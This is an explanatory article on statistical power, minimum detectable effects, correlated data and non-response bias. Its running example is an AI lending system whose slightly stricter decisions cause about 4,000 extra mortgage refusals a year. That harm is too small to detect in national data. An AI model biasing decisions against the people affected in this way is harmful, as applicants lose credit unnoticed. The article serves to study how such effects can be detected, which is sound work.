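# Statistical Power, Sample Size and Time of Emergence for Small Systematic Effects

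## What it means for a small effect to be hidden by noise

Many quantities that governments and researchers track, such as the unemployment rate or the share of loan applications approved, fluctuate from year to year for reasons nobody controls. An influence that pushes such a quantity in one direction by less than its usual fluctuation is hard to detect. Statisticians developed the standard tools for this problem in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly for experiments. Climate scientists later worked on a version with only one record to study, where the main question is how long that record has to be.

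The problem also arises when institutions hand large numbers of similar decisions to an AI system. Suppose mortgage lenders across a country come to rely on one system for a large share of their home-purchase applications. The system is slightly stricter than the loan officers it replaced, so the national approval rate is a tenth of a percentage point lower each year than it would otherwise have been. With four million applications decided a year, that means 4,000 additional refusals. An observer sees only the annual approval rate.

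In real lending data, the change from one year to the next can be several times larger than the shift in the example. The CFPB's *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024), the US consumer finance regulator's summary of what lenders must report by law, gives the share of home-purchase applications that lenders denied from 2018 to 2023. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives approval rates of 90.2%, 91.1%, 90.7%, 91.7%, 90.9% and 90.6%. The smallest change between neighbouring years is 0.3 points, three times the shift in the example. Other kinds of credit have varied more. Denials of refinancing applications rose from 13.2% in 2020 to 32.7% in 2023. In the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026), the rejection rate for credit of any kind fell from 23.1% in June 2025 to 16.1% a year later, although some of that fall will be due to which consumers happened to be in the sample.

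### Noise, false alarms and misses

The approval rate is the outcome, in statistical terms, and noise is the variation in it that would occur without the effect, for instance because interest rates moved or different people applied. Noise is usually measured by its standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the typical distance between one year's value and the average. For the six approval rates above, σ is about 0.5 points. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only six years, which include a pandemic. Under the usual assumptions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 points. Even at 0.3, the noise is three times the size of the shift.

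Very little of this noise comes from chance in individual applications. If four million applications were independent draws, each with a 91% chance of approval, the yearly approval rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.014 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is about 35 times larger, because a change in interest rates or house prices affects all applicants at once.

Subtracting the average of the ten years before the lenders adopted the system from the average of the ten years after gives a more reliable estimate of its effect than comparing single years. The estimate is still uncertain, because chance variation could have produced a different number over the same twenty years. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across hypothetical repetitions of those years. It describes how far off the estimate is likely to be, whereas σ describes how much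 the individual years vary. If σ is 0.5 points and the years are independent, the standard error is about 0.22 points.

To decide whether an estimate is more than luck, researchers usually begin with a null hypothesis, in this case that the AI system made no difference to the approval rate. A test of this hypothesis can lead to a false alarm (a type I error), where the observer concludes that there is an effect when there is none, or a miss (a type II error), where the test fails to show a real effect. Djimeu and Houndolo (2016), in *Power calculation for causal inference in social science*, a manual for people who evaluate development programmes, explain that a false alarm wastes money on a programme that does nothing, while a miss may end one that works. When the effect is a harm, a miss means that the harm continues.

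The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the researcher accepts in advance, usually 5%. The researcher then computes a P value from the data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the analysis were correct. A result is significant when the P value is at or below the chosen level. To get a significant result, the observer of the approval rate needs an estimate at least 0.44 points from zero, more than four times the real shift.

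Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real. The textbook chapter *Power Analysis* explains it with two bell curves. One shows the estimates that many repetitions would give if the effect were zero. The other has the same shape but peaks at the true effect, and power is the share of this second curve beyond the cut-off for significance. In the chapter's example, an effect of 0.2 gives a power of 95%. Halving the effect makes the curves overlap more, which lowers power to 44%. Making the sample ten times as large then narrows both curves and raises power to nearly 100%.

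Social scientists conventionally aim for a power of 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect they are looking for. The observer in the lending example has a power of about 7%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms the same test would produce if the AI system had changed nothing. About one in nine of the significant results would point the wrong way, towards a higher approval rate.

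### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose the estimate happens to equal the true effect, a fall of 0.1 points. The P value is then about 0.65, far from significant, and an observer might wrongly report that the AI system has had no effect on lending.

A confidence interval shows what is wrong with that report. A 95% interval contains the effect sizes that the data do not contradict at the 5% level, or, put differently, every size whose own test would give a P value above 0.05. Here it runs from a fall of 0.54 points to a rise of 0.34. Zero is inside the interval. So is a fall of half a point, which would mean 20,000 additional refusals a year. The data cannot separate the two, and the value they fit best is the fall of 0.1 points, which is the estimate itself. (The 95% refers to the method. Over many valid uses, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect, which does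 not give any single interval a 95% chance of containing it.)

Medical researchers have mistaken nonsignificant results for evidence of no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed for differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also discusses 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five had significant results, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The nonsignificant results delayed recognition of streptokinase's benefit for a long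 time. An observer with a single national series cannot pool results as these researchers did.

The error is still common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a nonsignificant finding treated it as showing no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. The coders were strict. They counted phrases such as "the groups were similar" as errors, and when an article contained several statements, they chose the most revealing one, which was very often the mistaken one. Still, between 54% and 62% of articles explicitly denied an effect in the wider population.

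Reporting confidence intervals helps somewhat. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of Australian students in which 39% read a nonsignificant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. It also found that people at every level of training misread confidence intervals.

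How much this matters depends on what is at stake. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They are much less comfortable applying the same rule to possible public hazards, where a lack of clear evidence can become a reason to do nothing.

### Change, detectability and cause

Discussions of AI's effects on society easily confuse three separate questions: whether the outcome changed, whether a test would detect the change, and what caused it.

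An effect exists whether or not a test detects it. In the lending example, 4,000 more households a year do not get a mortgage either way. Greenland and colleagues object to the phrase "statistically significant effect" because an effect either exists or does not, and significance is a property of the test result. Detectability depends on the size of the effect, the noise and the length of the record, so the same shift can be clear in one country's data and undetectable in another's. Statistical power and the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant with a stated power, both describe detectability.

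A change can be obvious while its cause is not. The denial rate for refinancing applications in the United States rose from 14.2% in 2021 to 32.7% in 2023, which is clear without a statistical test. If lenders had adopted an AI system at the end of 2021, it would have appeared to more than double the denial rate. But over the same two years, mortgage rates roughly doubled and most of the people who used to refinance stopped applying. Changes in which lenders report can also mislead. The number of institutions reporting to the CFPB grew by 14.6% in 2023, probably because a court decision had brought smaller lenders back under the reporting rules. A different set of lenders can have a different approval rate even if no lender changes its behaviour.

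Conversely, a flat series can hide real changes. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, reports that the denial rate for home-purchase applications stayed at about 7% through 2025 (on a different basis from the CFPB's figures), while the share of denials citing too much debt relative to income rose from 35% to 42%. Many would-be buyers also stopped applying because they could see that they would not qualify. Opposing pressures like these can leave the total unchanged. Rounding to "about 7%" would in any case hide a shift of a tenth of a percentage point.

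In a randomised experiment, a detected difference is good evidence that the treatment had an effect, because chance decides who gets the treatment and is therefore the main rival explanation. National lending markets are not randomised, and the nearest substitute for a single series is to forecast what the outcome would have been without the intervention and measure how far the observed values depart from the forecast. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) set out this method for health policies in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*. It works best with a control series, and the start date of the intervention needs care because people may respond early. In Australia, prescriptions of the sedative alprazolam began to fall after restrictions were announced but before they took effect. Even a small P value does not prove that the intervention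 had an effect, because it can also arise when the null hypothesis is true but another assumption is false.

### Steps, ramps and errors that do not cancel

The shape of an effect matters as well as its size. Schaffer and colleagues distinguish a step, which is a sudden and lasting shift to a new level, from a ramp, which is a change in slope that begins at the intervention. If all lenders switched to the AI system on the same day, the approval rate would drop by a fixed amount δ, here 0.1 points, and stay there. If they adopted it gradually, the rate might fall by b = 0.02 points each year, reaching a total drop of 0.1 points in the fifth year and 0.2 points in the tenth. Gradual adoption seems more likely for most uses of AI, and it has the further drawback that the "before" period may have no clear end date.

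Both shapes are systematic effects, meaning that they keep the same direction from case to case, so they can matter despite being small. If careless loan officers get 2% of a million applications wrong at random, with errors equally likely to favour or hurt the applicant, nearly all of the 20,000 errors cancel in the total. Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals typically differ by about 140, which shifts the approval rate by 0.014 percentage points. If an AI system makes only 1,000 errors but all of them are refusals, none cancel, and the approval rate falls by 0.1 points. With ten million applications at the same error rates, the imbalance from random errors shrinks to less than 0.005 points, while the systematic shift is still 0.1.

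Averaging over years reduces the yearly noise in the same way, provided that each year's disturbance is largely unrelated to the next. The noise in the average shrinks as the record grows, while a step change keeps its full size, so a long enough record would eventually reveal it. Collecting more applications from the same year helps much less, because a disturbance such as a rise in interest rates affects all of that year's applicants and does not average out.

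## The smallest effect a sample can detect

A larger sample or a longer record shrinks the standard error, and anyone planning a study needs to know how small it must be. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed answering this with the minimum detectable effect (MDE), a single number in the units of the outcome. Researchers usually calculate it for a power of 80%. If a study of approval rates has an MDE of half a percentage point, a reader can see whether it could have found an effect of the size that matters.

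The simplest case compares two groups of independent observations. Suppose lenders send some applications, chosen at random, to an AI system and the rest to loan officers, then compare the approval rates. Let N be the total number of applications and P the share that the AI system decides. The noise σ is now the standard deviation from one application to the next, rather than from one year to the next as in the national series.

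### Where the formula comes from

The average of n independent cases has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ²/n. The AI system decides PN applications, so the variance of its approval rate is σ²/(PN). The loan officers decide the other (1−P)N, so the variance of theirs is σ²/((1−P)N). Because the two groups are independent, the variance of the difference between their approval rates is the sum of these two terms, which simplifies to σ²/(P(1−P)N). *Panel Data and Experimental Design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2019) gives the algebra. The standard error is the square root of this variance, σ/√(P(1−P)N).

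The rest of the formula comes from the two bell curves that illustrate power, now with this standard error as their width. The curve for no effect peaks at zero, and 5% of its area lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the peak, half on each side. An estimate therefore has to be at least that far from zero to be significant.

The second curve peaks at the true effect. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the peak sits on the cut-off, half the curve lies beyond it, and power is 50%. To reach 80%, the curve has to move further out. In any bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the peak, so the peak must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off. The distance from zero to the peak is then 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

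MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √(P(1−P)N)

The multiplier of 2.8 assumes the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level. For 90% power, the second number rises from 0.84 to 1.28, and the study needs about a third more data. Testing at the 1% level requires about 50% more data. The multiplier is also slightly larger in small samples, because researchers have to estimate σ from few observations. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, therefore takes both numbers from the t distribution, which has wider tails than the bell curve. With ten observations in each group, their sum is 2.96.

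A study can still detect effects smaller than its MDE. An effect half as large has a 29% chance of producing a significant result, and one equal to the MDE goes undetected one time in five. In *Guidance for Sample Size, Statistical Power, and Smallest Detectable Effect Size Calculations*, written for grant applicants in population health, Matthay (2020) warns that when the MDE is large, a null finding cannot rule out smaller effects that are still important. The comparison of the ten years before and after the lenders adopted the AI system has a standard error of 0.22 points, so its MDE is about 0.63 points, six times the real shift.

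### A tenth of the effect needs a hundred times the data

Solving the formula for the sample size gives

N = 7.84 × σ² / (P(1−P) × MDE²)

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the MDE, so halving the MDE quadruples the number of cases a study needs. Reducing it tenfold requires a hundred times as many.

For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate p, σ is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when the rate is 50%. At that rate, with equal groups, the MDE is 2.8/√N. Detecting a shift of one percentage point therefore takes about 78,400 cases, a tenth of a point about 7.84 million, and a hundredth of a point about 784 million.

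These effects are much smaller than those most studies look for. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 standard deviations as a small effect, which takes 784 cases to detect. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in a 50% rate is 0.002 standard deviations, one-hundredth of that size. J-PAL points out that Cohen's standards come from laboratory experiments with undergraduates, and that researchers have since argued that smaller effects are more realistic in fields such as education.

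Approval rates for home-purchase loans are nearer 91%, which lowers σ to about 0.29. The lenders would need about 2.6 million randomly assigned applications to detect a fall of a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than eight months' worth at four million a year. The national series, by contrast, had a power of only 7% after twenty years. The randomised comparison has more power because a rise in interest rates affects both groups and cancels out when the lenders subtract one approval rate from the other. The calculation assumes that applications are independent within each group, and correlated applications can provide far less information than the same number of independent ones.

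### Uneven groups, partial use and rare outcomes

The product P(1−P) is largest when the groups are equal. If the AI system decides only 10% of the applications, the product falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and detecting a one-point shift in a 50% rate takes about 218,000 cases instead of 78,400. At 1%, it takes nearly two million. The size of the smaller group limits what the sample can detect. Even if the loan officers decided an unlimited number of applications, the AI system would have to decide about 19,600 for a one-point shift to be detectable.

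Unequal groups can still make sense when each case costs more in one group than in the other. According to J-PAL, the best ratio of group sizes is the square root of the inverse cost ratio, so if a treated case costs four times as much as an untreated one, the study should have twice as many untreated cases as treated ones.

If only half the people in the treated group receive the treatment, the average difference between the groups is half as large, and the study needs four times the sample. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between regions or companies that use AI to different degrees. If an AI system decides 10% of the applications at the lenders that have adopted it, and none elsewhere, its effect on those lenders' overall approval rate is a tenth of its effect on the applications it handles, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many cases.

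Rare outcomes are easier or harder to study depending on how the researcher states the effect. The table gives the total number of cases for two equal groups.

| Usual rate of the outcome | Cases to detect a shift of 0.1 percentage points | Cases to detect a change of 1% of the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.84 million | 314,000 |
| 10% | 2.82 million | 2.82 million |
| 1% | 310,000 | 31 million |

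A rare outcome has a smaller σ, so a fixed shift of 0.1 percentage points is easier to detect. That shift is also a much larger proportional change, because it moves a 1% rate by a tenth of its value. A given proportional change is harder to detect when the outcome is rare. An AI system that raised the frequency of a rare medical error by 1% would be much harder to catch than one that changed a common decision by the same proportion.

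### What it takes to measure the return on advertising

Advertisers have a strong financial reason to measure small effects, and large online platforms let them randomise who sees an advertisement. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of advertising spending. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

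Small effects on sales are hard to detect because spending varies so much from person to person. Most people buy nothing from a given retailer in a given fortnight, while a few spend a lot. The standard deviation of sales per person was commonly about ten times the average.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical campaign using the median figures from the 19 retail experiments. The advertisements cost 14 cents per person. Customers spend $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a return of 25%, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person, which is 5% of average sales but only about 1/200 of the standard deviation.

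By the MDE formula, detecting those 35 cents takes 1.44 million people split into two equal groups. Lewis and Rao's calculation, which uses a one-sided test, gives a power of about 95% with two million people. With 200,000, the advertiser would miss the effect 74% of the time.

Detecting the 35-cent effect shows only that the advertisements raised sales, not that they were worth the money. The campaign covers its cost if it raises sales by 28 cents, so 35 cents is a return of 25% but only 7 cents more than breaking even. Detecting that difference, which is a fifth of the original effect, takes 25 times as much data, or 36 million people. A return of 10% is only 2.8 cents more than breaking even, and detecting it would take about 225 million people.

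Of the 25 real advertising experiments that Lewis and Rao analyzed, ten had enough power to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect on sales. Three could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from breaking even. None could reliably distinguish a return of 10% from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so. These counts require a power of about 91% in a one-sided test. In their published paper, Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than ten million person-weeks (a person-week is one person observed for one week).

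The firms were large and well known, and Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products. The advertisers also had not designed every experiment to be as precise as possible. Better designs would have helped some of the experiments, but most design improvements could not close a 61-fold shortfall.

Using ordinary sales records instead of a randomised experiment would introduce a worse problem, because advertisers deliberately show advertisements to likely customers. Lewis and Rao consider an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each extra purchase, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times larger than the effect the advertiser wants to measure, and collecting more data would not remove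 it.

### When a weak study finds something

When a study with low power produces a significant result, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so if the true effect is much smaller than that, every significant estimate exaggerates its size.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, distinguish two ways such results mislead. A sign error (type S) is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. A magnitude error (type M) is a significant estimate that is too large. They measure magnitude error by the average ratio of significant estimates to the true effect, ignoring signs.

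Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans which reported that the most attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Of these parents' first-born children, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 points had a P value of 0.015 and a standard error of 3.3 points, so no difference below about 6.5 points could have been statistically significant. But research on sex ratios at birth has mostly found differences of around one point, even for factors such as race and parental age, and they expected any real effect of attractiveness to be well below that.

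If the true difference were 0.1 points, a significant result from this study would have a 46% chance of pointing the wrong way and would on average be 77 times too large. If the true difference were 1 point, the chance of the wrong sign would still be 19%, and the result would on average be eight times too large. Gelman and Carlin say that studying an effect of 0.1 points would take a million people or more, but this is an arithmetic slip. They wanted a standard error half the size of the effect, which requires four million people by their formula. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 7.84 million, as above.

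At 80% power, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become serious below about 10%. The before-and-after comparison of approval rates has 7% power, so it is prone to both. Its significant results would overstate the 0.1-point shift about fivefold on average, and an observer who got one would probably report a change of around half a point.

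Power this low is common in some fields. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues) used more than 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 political science articles to estimate that the median analysis had about 10% power. Only about one test in ten reached 80%. At 10% power, the true effect is about 0.65 standard errors, so any significant estimate must be at least three times the size of the true effect. Researchers who plan a study around such an estimate will collect at most a ninth of the data they need.

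*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and co-authors, argues that these two measures help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results. It recommends replacing the sign error with a test of whether an effect exceeds some minimum size that matters. For the magnitude error, it suggests instead reporting either the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that would have been significant) or an estimate corrected for selection.

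In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) also criticized Gelman's remark that he would not typically use the measures in his own work. Gelman replied that he rarely selects results by their significance, the practice the measures were meant to expose, and that he still recommends the measures to researchers who do. Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effects. A practical advantage of the critical effect size is that researchers can calculate it without guessing the true effect. In the lending example it is 0.44 points, so anyone who believes the real shift is about 0.1 can see that a significant estimate would overstate it.

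### Power calculated after the result is known

Researchers who get a nonsignificant result often want to know whether their study was too weak. To address this, some statistical packages report observed power, the power the study would have if the true effect were equal to the study's estimate.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that observed power adds no information to the P value. For a given test and significance level, the estimate divided by its standard error determines both, so each can be calculated from the other. In the tests considered here, a P value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a P value of 0.20 to about 25%. In the lending example, an estimated fall of 0.1 points had a P value of 0.65, which corresponds to an observed power of 7%. This matches the study's real power only because the example assumed an estimate equal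 to the true effect. If the estimate had been zero, observed power would have been 5%, although the study would have been just as sensitive.

In these tests a nonsignificant result therefore always comes with low observed power, so a researcher can never use observed power to show that a study had high power and still found nothing. Of two nonsignificant studies, the one with higher observed power has the lower P value, so its data fit the absence of an effect less well. Yet someone who relies on observed power would treat that study as better evidence of no effect.

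Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), an article on a blog about the reliability of published research, accepts this argument for a single nonsignificant result but disputes a general ban. It discusses a study of 126 participants with an estimated effect of 0.43 standard deviations and a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.80, so the study's true power could have been anywhere from 6% to 99%. A researcher who uses the same estimate to plan a new study faces the same uncertainty, although few people object to that. The article also defends power estimates for whole sets of studies. If the estimates imply that about half the studies should have reached significance and nearly all of them did, researchers or journals have probably left out nonsignificant results. Both uses are reasonable, but neither helps an observer interpret a single nonsignificant result from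 one national series.

Hoenig and Heisey's argument about observed power does not apply when power is calculated for an effect size chosen using information from outside the study, as Gelman and Carlin do. The 7% power in the lending example was calculated this way, using the assumed shift of 0.1 points. Even a properly calculated MDE, though, is not an upper limit on the true effect. Suppose the before-and-after comparison had produced an estimated fall of 0.4 points, which is not significant. The 95% confidence interval would extend to a fall of 0.84 points, so the true fall could still be larger than the MDE of 0.63 points. For example, the data would not exclude a true fall of 0.8 points, even though a fall of that size would have given a significant result about 95% of the time.

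Hoenig and Heisey recommend using the confidence interval to decide which effects remain plausible. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher can use an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter. The researcher chooses the largest effect that would not matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. If the estimate in the lending example were a fall of 0.1 points, the 90% interval would run from a fall of 0.47 to a rise of 0.27. The observer could then claim that any effect on the approval rate was smaller than half a point, but not that it was smaller than a tenth of a point.

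## Correlated data and the effective sample size

The sample sizes in the previous section count independent cases, but real records are rarely independent. Two mortgage applications that reach the same lender in the same month face the same rules and housing market, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The second application therefore adds less information than one from an unrelated lender would. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. In national data, it can be one-thousandth of the number of records.

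### Groups of similar cases

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike outcomes within one group are. At 0 they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and at 1 they are identical. Suppose a group contains m observations, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² from the observations themselves plus m(m−1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

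σ²/m × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

If the observations were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this variance by the expression in brackets, which is called the design effect in survey statistics. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

Even a very small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. With 10,000 applications per lender and ρ = 0.001, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.001, or about 11, so each lender's applications carry as much information as about 909 independent ones. The MDE is √11, or about 3.3, times what it would be if the applications were independent. Collecting more applications from the same lender soon adds little information, because the effective sample size per lender cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here.

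In the previous section, detecting a fall of a tenth of a percentage point in the approval rate took about 2.6 million randomly assigned applications. If researchers instead assigned whole lenders to the AI system or to loan officers, they would need about 28 million applications from roughly 2,800 lenders. Even with unlimited applications from each lender, they would still need about 2,600 lenders.

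The design effect applies when whole groups receive the treatment, or when the researcher has sampled whole groups and wants to generalise to others. Burlig and colleagues prove that when researchers instead assign individual units at random and measure them once, the usual standard error is correct on average even if the units' outcomes are correlated. Each lender then has applications on both sides of the comparison, so whatever its applicants have in common largely cancels.

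The number of groups matters too, because the usual correction for clustering underestimates the variance when there are few groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, the standard minimum is about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

### Millions of decisions by one model

When one AI system makes a million decisions, the effective sample size depends on the claim. If the claim is about how this system treats applicants like these, the system is fixed, and its decisions can count as independent observations as long as it handles each application separately. A million decisions can then give a very precise estimate of the system's bias.

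If the claim is about AI lending systems in general, or about the next version of this one, the unit of analysis is the model. A million decisions by one model then count as a single observation, because they contain no information about how much models differ. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methods paper for psychologists who study language models, similarly notes that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's range of outputs, but that treating them as answers from different people inflates the effective sample size. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this error pseudoreplication and advises researchers to define the unit of analysis before running the experiment.

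Test questions can form groups as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a design effect of about 9, so the questions were worth about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error.

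Asking the model each question several times is a poor substitute for adding more questions. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

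Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge whether the second sentence followed from the first in 1,000 pairs. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives a design effect of 4.1 and makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

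In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the exercise with 32 models and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on three tasks. The count depends on what the panel is for. When they measured how closely the panel's votes matched the full spread of human answers, the same models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Both studies used language tasks on which people often disagree, so the figures may not carry over to lending, but they make it risky to assume that the biases of competing AI systems would cancel out across a market.

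### How 8,387 observations became 870

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of language models as judges, shows how much the choice of unit can change a result. It tested whether a model's earlier verdicts influence its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a comment was appropriate. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Earlier verdicts of any kind moved the models towards "no" by an average of about five percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations of the individual scores.

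The analysis contains 8,387 scores, each comparing ten answers after a history with the answers in a fresh conversation. The scores cover only 63 items, about 133 per item. Scores for the same item had a correlation of 0.066, which gives a design effect of 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7 and an effective sample size that Temkit rounds to 870.

Temkit states that 870 observations give 80% power to detect a shift of about 0.10 standard deviations. The study divides the 5% significance level by 22 to allow for 22 tests, so an estimate has to be 3.05 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Because each score is already a difference, the minimum detectable effect is (3.05 + 0.84)/√870, or 0.13 standard deviations. The stated 0.10 is close to the 0.095 that the formula gives for an ordinary 5% test. At the corrected level, the study would detect a shift of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The observed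 shift of 0.17 is above 0.13, so the error does not affect the main finding.

The problem is larger if the claim is about language models in general. Temkit corrected only for items, because the correlation within items was higher than the correlation within models (0.026). But each model produced about 700 scores, so the smaller correlation inflates the variance more. Counting both sources gives a design effect of about 28 and an effective sample size of about 300. The MDE at the corrected level is then 0.22, larger than the observed shift. The study provides strong evidence that these twelve models are susceptible, but much weaker evidence about other models.

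### Shocks that affect everyone at once

Records from the same period also form a group, because they share disturbances such as a rise in interest rates. Suppose these common shocks have standard deviation τ and are independent from one period to the next, while individual outcomes vary around each period's level with standard deviation σ. For an average over k periods and n records in total, the expected squared error is

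τ²/k + σ²/n

Adding records reduces only the second term, so the standard error cannot fall below τ/√k. Only adding periods can lower that limit.

In the lending example, τ is about 0.5 percentage points and σ is about 29. With ten years of data and four million applications a year, the standard error of the average approval rate is 0.16 points, almost all of it from the common shocks. Keeping only 10,000 randomly chosen applications a year would raise the standard error only to 0.18. For estimating the long-run approval rate, each year's four million applications provide as much information as about 3,300 independent ones, a design effect of about 1,200.

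Burlig and colleagues say random shocks of this kind are typical of most economic datasets. A single national series has no comparison group to cancel them out.

### Errors that never average out

The common-shock floor falls as years of data accumulate, but the error from a biased data source may not. If a dataset always leaves out the same kind of applicant, its average is off by B every year. The expected squared error is then τ²/k + σ²/n + B², and adding records or years does not reduce B².

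Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this kind of error. Let f be the share of the population in the dataset, and let r be the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and having the outcome. The difference between the dataset's average and the true average is

r × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The formula assumes nothing about how people entered the dataset, only that the recorded values are correct. Meng calls r the data defect correlation. Under simple random sampling, r is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in magnitude, where N is the population size. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, that is less than 0.0001. When people choose whether to respond, r can be much larger.

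From a large survey of that election, Meng estimated that r was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, meaning that his voters were slightly less likely to respond or to report their choice. Meng then considered a hypothetical survey of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, with the same r. If support were near 50%, the survey would be wrong by 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, although the usual margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point. A simple random sample of about 400 people would be equally accurate.

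The formula uses sample size only as a share of the population. With r = 0.05, a dataset covering half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, would also be worth no more than a random sample of 400. With the same r, a larger dataset mostly makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Analysts cannot estimate r from the dataset alone, because it has no data on the people left out. Meng could estimate it only because the election revealed the true vote.

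Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, ran a similar test on the 2024 election, using a survey of 60,000 Americans whom the pollster had matched to the adult population on characteristics such as sex and race. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sample sizes for predicting Trump's vote share were only 12 to 22. Texas, with 4,222 respondents, had an effective sample size of 19, and Wyoming, with 88, had one of 17. They were this close because the effective size depends on the share of a state's voters who are surveyed, which was similar in every state.

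Those figures come from unweighted responses, whereas pollsters normally weight responses before publishing. They also include people who did not vote, although restricting the sample to confirmed voters lowered the typical error only from 13 to 12 percentage points. Correcting each state's estimate with the average defect from 2016 lowered the typical error to 5 points, because the bias was similar in both elections, which nobody could have known beforehand.

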